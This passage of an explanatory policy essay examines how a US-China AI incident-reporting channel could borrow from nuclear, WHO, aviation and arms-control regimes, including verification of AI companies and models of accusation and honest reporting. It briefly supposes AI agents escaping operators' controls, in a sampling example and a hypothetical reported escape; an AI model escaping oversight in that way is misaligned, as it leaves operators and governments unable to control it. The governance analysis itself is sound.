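Military incidents may belong in a different channel. The Chinese and American armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details. An American official who wanted to tell Beijing about the near-boarding of a Chinese ship would have had trouble knowing which channel to use. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American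 counterpart.

Two wider initiatives also cover sharing information about incidents. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed. The second initiative, the "Manchester Compact", is still only a proposal. Britain wants to negotiate it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, and it would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents as well as independent checks.

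### Earlier rules on nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments have quickly written much more detailed reporting rules before. They negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1986. A country must report "forthwith" any accident whose radioactive release could matter for safety in another country. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then the assumed cause and its own measurements as they become available. Each member names a contact point that operates around the clock. Affected countries can ask for more information, and the reporting country should answer promptly where practicable.

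The convention still depends on the country that had the accident to report it. When radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe in 2017, the IAEA could ask governments what they knew, but it had no right to inspect Mayak or overrule Russia's denial. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report the release, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless. An AI agreement that required reports only of serious harm abroad would allow the same excuse. The convention also exempts accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognized nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

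The WHO has stronger rights, largely because of SARS. Its old rules covered only a few named diseases and relied on governments' own reports. The International Health Regulations of 2005 cover any event that might become an international emergency. Officials answer four questions about it:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
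- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also use unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors, and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

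In Wuhan, the WHO used these rights and got a fairly quick but incomplete answer. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of the city's health commission. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials reported 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause on 3 January. The reply was late, but it gave other governments an official figure to question. They didn't learn from it that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO had no right to enter Wuhan without permission and couldn't penalize China for leaving things out.

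The four questions would be easy to adapt. Officials could ask whether an AI system acted outside its operators' control, whether its safeguards failed in an unexpected way, whether it could reach computers abroad, and whether people in other countries use the same model. They could answer most of these within a day, before anyone knew the root cause. If two yes answers were enough, the Australian incident would have counted.

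### Inspectors who can use outside information

Until 1991 the IAEA's nuclear inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA's board then confirmed that inspectors could use information from other governments and demand access to undeclared sites.

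The inspectors soon used both rights in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

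The outside information exposed North Korea's false declaration within about a year. The IAEA did not get the access it demanded, but the refusal gave its board grounds to find North Korea in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. Without a written right of access, North Korea could have called its refusal an ordinary exercise of sovereignty.

Inspectors also have to be able to reject outside information. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The US government had cited the supposed purchase in its case for war. The IAEA's own experts had found wrong names and titles in the documents. An AI agreement would have no such check on false information if its secretariat only passed on American or Chinese intelligence.

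The treaty against biological weapons, in force since 1975, shows how accusations can go unresolved when an agreement has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could have vetoed any investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 2022 Russia used the procedure to accuse the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Because no neutral body had examined the evidence, the vote mainly reflected alliances.

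Inspection rights that look strong in a treaty can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No country has ever done so. A government that demands one and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may face a similar demand in return. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they don't imply an accusation.

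### What foreign investigators added after the China Eastern crash

In March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, but the countries where the plane was designed and built may send representatives. American investigators therefore took part and helped recover data from the flight recorders. The rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year if possible. If the final report takes longer, the investigators should publish an interim statement on each anniversary.

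China published a summary of its preliminary findings on time, but the summary didn't explain the dive. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to people familiar with the American assessment, someone in the cockpit had deliberately pushed the plane down. Three years after the crash China still hadn't published a final report. In 2025 its aviation regulator reportedly refused a request for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

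The deadlines didn't force China to explain the crash, because nobody can enforce them. The right to take part was much more effective, since it gave evidence to people Beijing doesn't control. But the public learned of their assessment only through a leak, because the rules forbid foreign representatives to release information without the consent of the country leading the investigation.

The rules give this right to countries with a stake in the plane, and an AI agreement could copy that approach. If a Chinese company had an accident with an American model, or an American company with a Chinese one, investigators from the developer's country could see the logs. Open-weight models complicate this, because a developer may not know who is using its model. Secret military models would presumably remain outside the arrangement.

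Of these rights, the WHO's power to ask a government about unofficial reports would probably be the easiest to add to the US-China channel. It doesn't require inspectors or laboratory access. But it works better when a neutral body asks, because a question from the US may reveal what American spies know, and China may treat it as an accusation.

### How inspectors could check AI companies

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI development focus on large data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one approach fails or a government defeats it, another may still detect a violation. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested.

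The most developed idea for checking a declared training run resembles a tax audit. The company records what its chips do and gives inspectors cryptographic hashes of the records, so it can't change them later. The inspectors then choose pieces of the work at random, and the company has to reproduce them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared work happened. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so both sides have to agree on a tolerance.

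A few hundred random checks can detect cheating if it is common enough. If 1% of the declared work were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. AI incidents are much rarer. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions in a month and agents escape their controls in 100 of them, or 0.01%. A sample of 300 sessions would have only a 3% chance of including an escape. Inspectors would need to read about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance, and many of those would contain customers' private data. They would do better to concentrate on sessions flagged by the company's own monitoring, but then they would depend on that monitoring.

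Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), emphasize that access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre and count the chips doesn't need tamper-proof chips that report their location. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, examines how states could verify each of several possible agreements. Starting from the agreement is useful because a ban on very large training runs and a promise to test models before release need different inspections.

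A June 2026 catalogue of verification methods covers restrictions on AI research itself, which are harder to check than limits on large training runs. A small team can test a new training method on a few hundred chips, far too few for satellites to detect reliably, and a forbidden experiment may use the same equipment and software as a permitted one. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviews, internal documents and insiders.

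Under every proposal, the hardest claims to verify are negative ones, such as a statement that a country has no undeclared training runs. Even in its strongest conclusions, the IAEA, with decades of experience, says only that it has found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear activities. It reaches those conclusions by accounting for known material in detail and looking for inconsistencies.

An AI agreement could similarly replace one broad claim that no incidents happened with many narrower ones. Every large data centre could file a monthly statement, signed by a named manager, that it had no reportable incidents. Members of the biological weapons treaty already have a "nothing to declare" form, though only about half of them submit their yearly declarations. A signed statement doesn't prove that nothing happened, but it commits a data centre that might otherwise have said nothing to a claim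 that one leaked log can disprove. It also makes a manager who hid an accident from the ministry personally responsible for a false statement.

### Access that reveals too much

Access may not solve the problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but what they reveal may also help an enemy attack it. An agreement is possible only if a country can safely give as much access as the other side needs. Otherwise, two governments can't reach an agreement even if both want to limit their weapons and would comply.

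The main case is Iraq after the Gulf War. UN inspectors had to look for weapons at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security services, and those visits could also show the United States how he was protected. He had good reason to worry. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed facilities of the units that guarded him, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq's resistance to inspections looked like evidence of hidden weapons, but fear of attack could also explain much of it.

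Democracies also weigh the benefits of inspections against the risk to their secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, arguing that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats.

AI may be an especially hard case for agreements that rely on inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how easily inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are hardest when the two uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to see a great deal to learn anything. The same AI model can summarize medical records and intelligence reports, often on the same kind of chip. Inspecting AI could also give away more than inspecting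 missiles, because someone who gains access to a model's weights may be able to copy the whole model.

The technical proposals are meant to reduce how much inspectors have to see. A sealed computer could run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result, or confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the data. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it. Building it together from parts chosen at random would help, though two countries that accuse each other of hacking may still struggle to agree on a design.

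Incident reports reveal less than inspections, but they can still be dangerous. If Washington had sent Beijing a full account of the Hugging Face breach before the manufacturer had repaired the software flaw involved, it would have given Chinese intelligence a new way to break into computers. A similar Chinese report to Washington would give American intelligence the same advantage. The first alert could therefore give the time, the systems affected and the danger to others, and withhold the technique until a repair was available. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

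### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose that 2% of states violate an agreement, and that a detection method flags 90% of the violators but also 5% of the states that comply. Of 1,000 cases, 20 would be violations, and the method would flag 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 compliant cases. Only 18 of the 67 flagged cases, or about 27%, would be real violations, so a government that accused every flagged state would be wrong almost three times out of four.

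A second source helps a lot if it makes its mistakes independently. Suppose it has the same accuracy. It would flag about 16 of the 18 real violations again, but only two or three of the 49 false alarms:

| Evidence against a state | Chance that it is violating |
|---|---|
| One source flags it | 27% |
| Both sources flag it, with independent errors | 87% |
| Both sources flag it, but half of the first source's false alarms also mislead the second | 39% |
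| The first source flags it and the second, independent source doesn't | 4% |

The situation in the third row is common. Dozens of outlets repeated CNN's report about the Chinese ship, and the estimates of chip smuggling were based on one another. Two intelligence agencies may also have the same informant. Investigators should therefore look for a different kind of source, such as electricity records to check a witness's story, even if it is somewhat less accurate. However, if they wait for both sources to flag a violation, they would catch only 81% of violators.

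The general rule uses odds. If *p* is the share of states that violate, *d* the share of violators that a source flags and *f* the share of compliant states that it flags, then:

odds of a violation after one flag = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* / *f*

Each further independent source that flags the state multiplies the odds by its own *d* / *f*, which is 18 in the example. The most uncertain number is *p*, because only a few countries develop the most capable AI and nobody has a record of past violations. A government that thinks 20% of states cheat would put the chance of a violation at 82% after a single flag. Washington and Beijing could look at the same satellite picture and trust the same analysts but still disagree about whether to act, because they already had different opinions of the accused country.

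A flag is therefore better used as grounds for a private question than for a public accusation. The answer may settle the matter, and outsiders can also learn something from a refusal. Suppose that 90% of violators would refuse to answer, and that 30% of compliant states would also refuse, to protect secrets. If a state flagged by one source refused, the chance that it was violating would rise from 27% to 52%. That would justify further investigation but not sanctions. If the agreement offered a way to answer without revealing secrets, fewer compliant states would refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation.

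### The price of an honest report

South African scientists discovered the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. By the next evening Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and many other countries soon followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The bans may have slowed its spread a little, but they showed other governments that they could suffer less by reporting late.

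A simple model shows how this affects the choice to report. A government that cares only about its own costs will report an incident if:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure after concealment

Suppose a government would lose 10 units from reporting an incident honestly, through lost sales, new restrictions and embarrassment, and 30 units if it were caught covering the incident up. It then does better to conceal the incident unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. If other countries reduced the loss from honest reporting to 3 units, the government would do better to report whenever the chance of exposure was above one in ten. Outsiders have little chance of discovering an incident inside a closed laboratory, so reducing the loss from reporting may be the only practical way to encourage honesty there.

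Disclosing an AI incident to the United States currently looks risky for China. Two days before the Shenzhen summit began, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented abroad, and after the summit Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models, as AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official who told Washington that a model had escaped its controls could expect supporters of further restrictions to cite the report. An American official would have similar worries, since Chinese state media quickly wrote about the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

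Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and removes names before sharing them.

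The United States and China could promise not to use a report made promptly through the channel as grounds for sanctions or export controls. They could still act on information obtained elsewhere, and late or false reports would not be protected. Such a promise would also be hard to verify. If Washington restricted a Chinese company three months after Beijing had reported an accident there, Washington could say it had other reasons, and Beijing would have no way to check. The promise would probably be more credible for near misses, which cause little public anger and so give politicians less reason to break it.

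Governments will also have to resist judging each other by the number of reports. If the United States reported 30 incidents in the first year and China reported two, newspapers would probably call American AI more dangerous, even if the United States had only searched more thoroughly. The two governments could reduce this temptation by keeping the totals confidential at first, but then outsiders could not compare them with independent incident records. They could instead publish the totals alongside the number of data centres, companies and agents each country monitors, so that a country with two reports and hardly any monitoring would get no credit for its low count.
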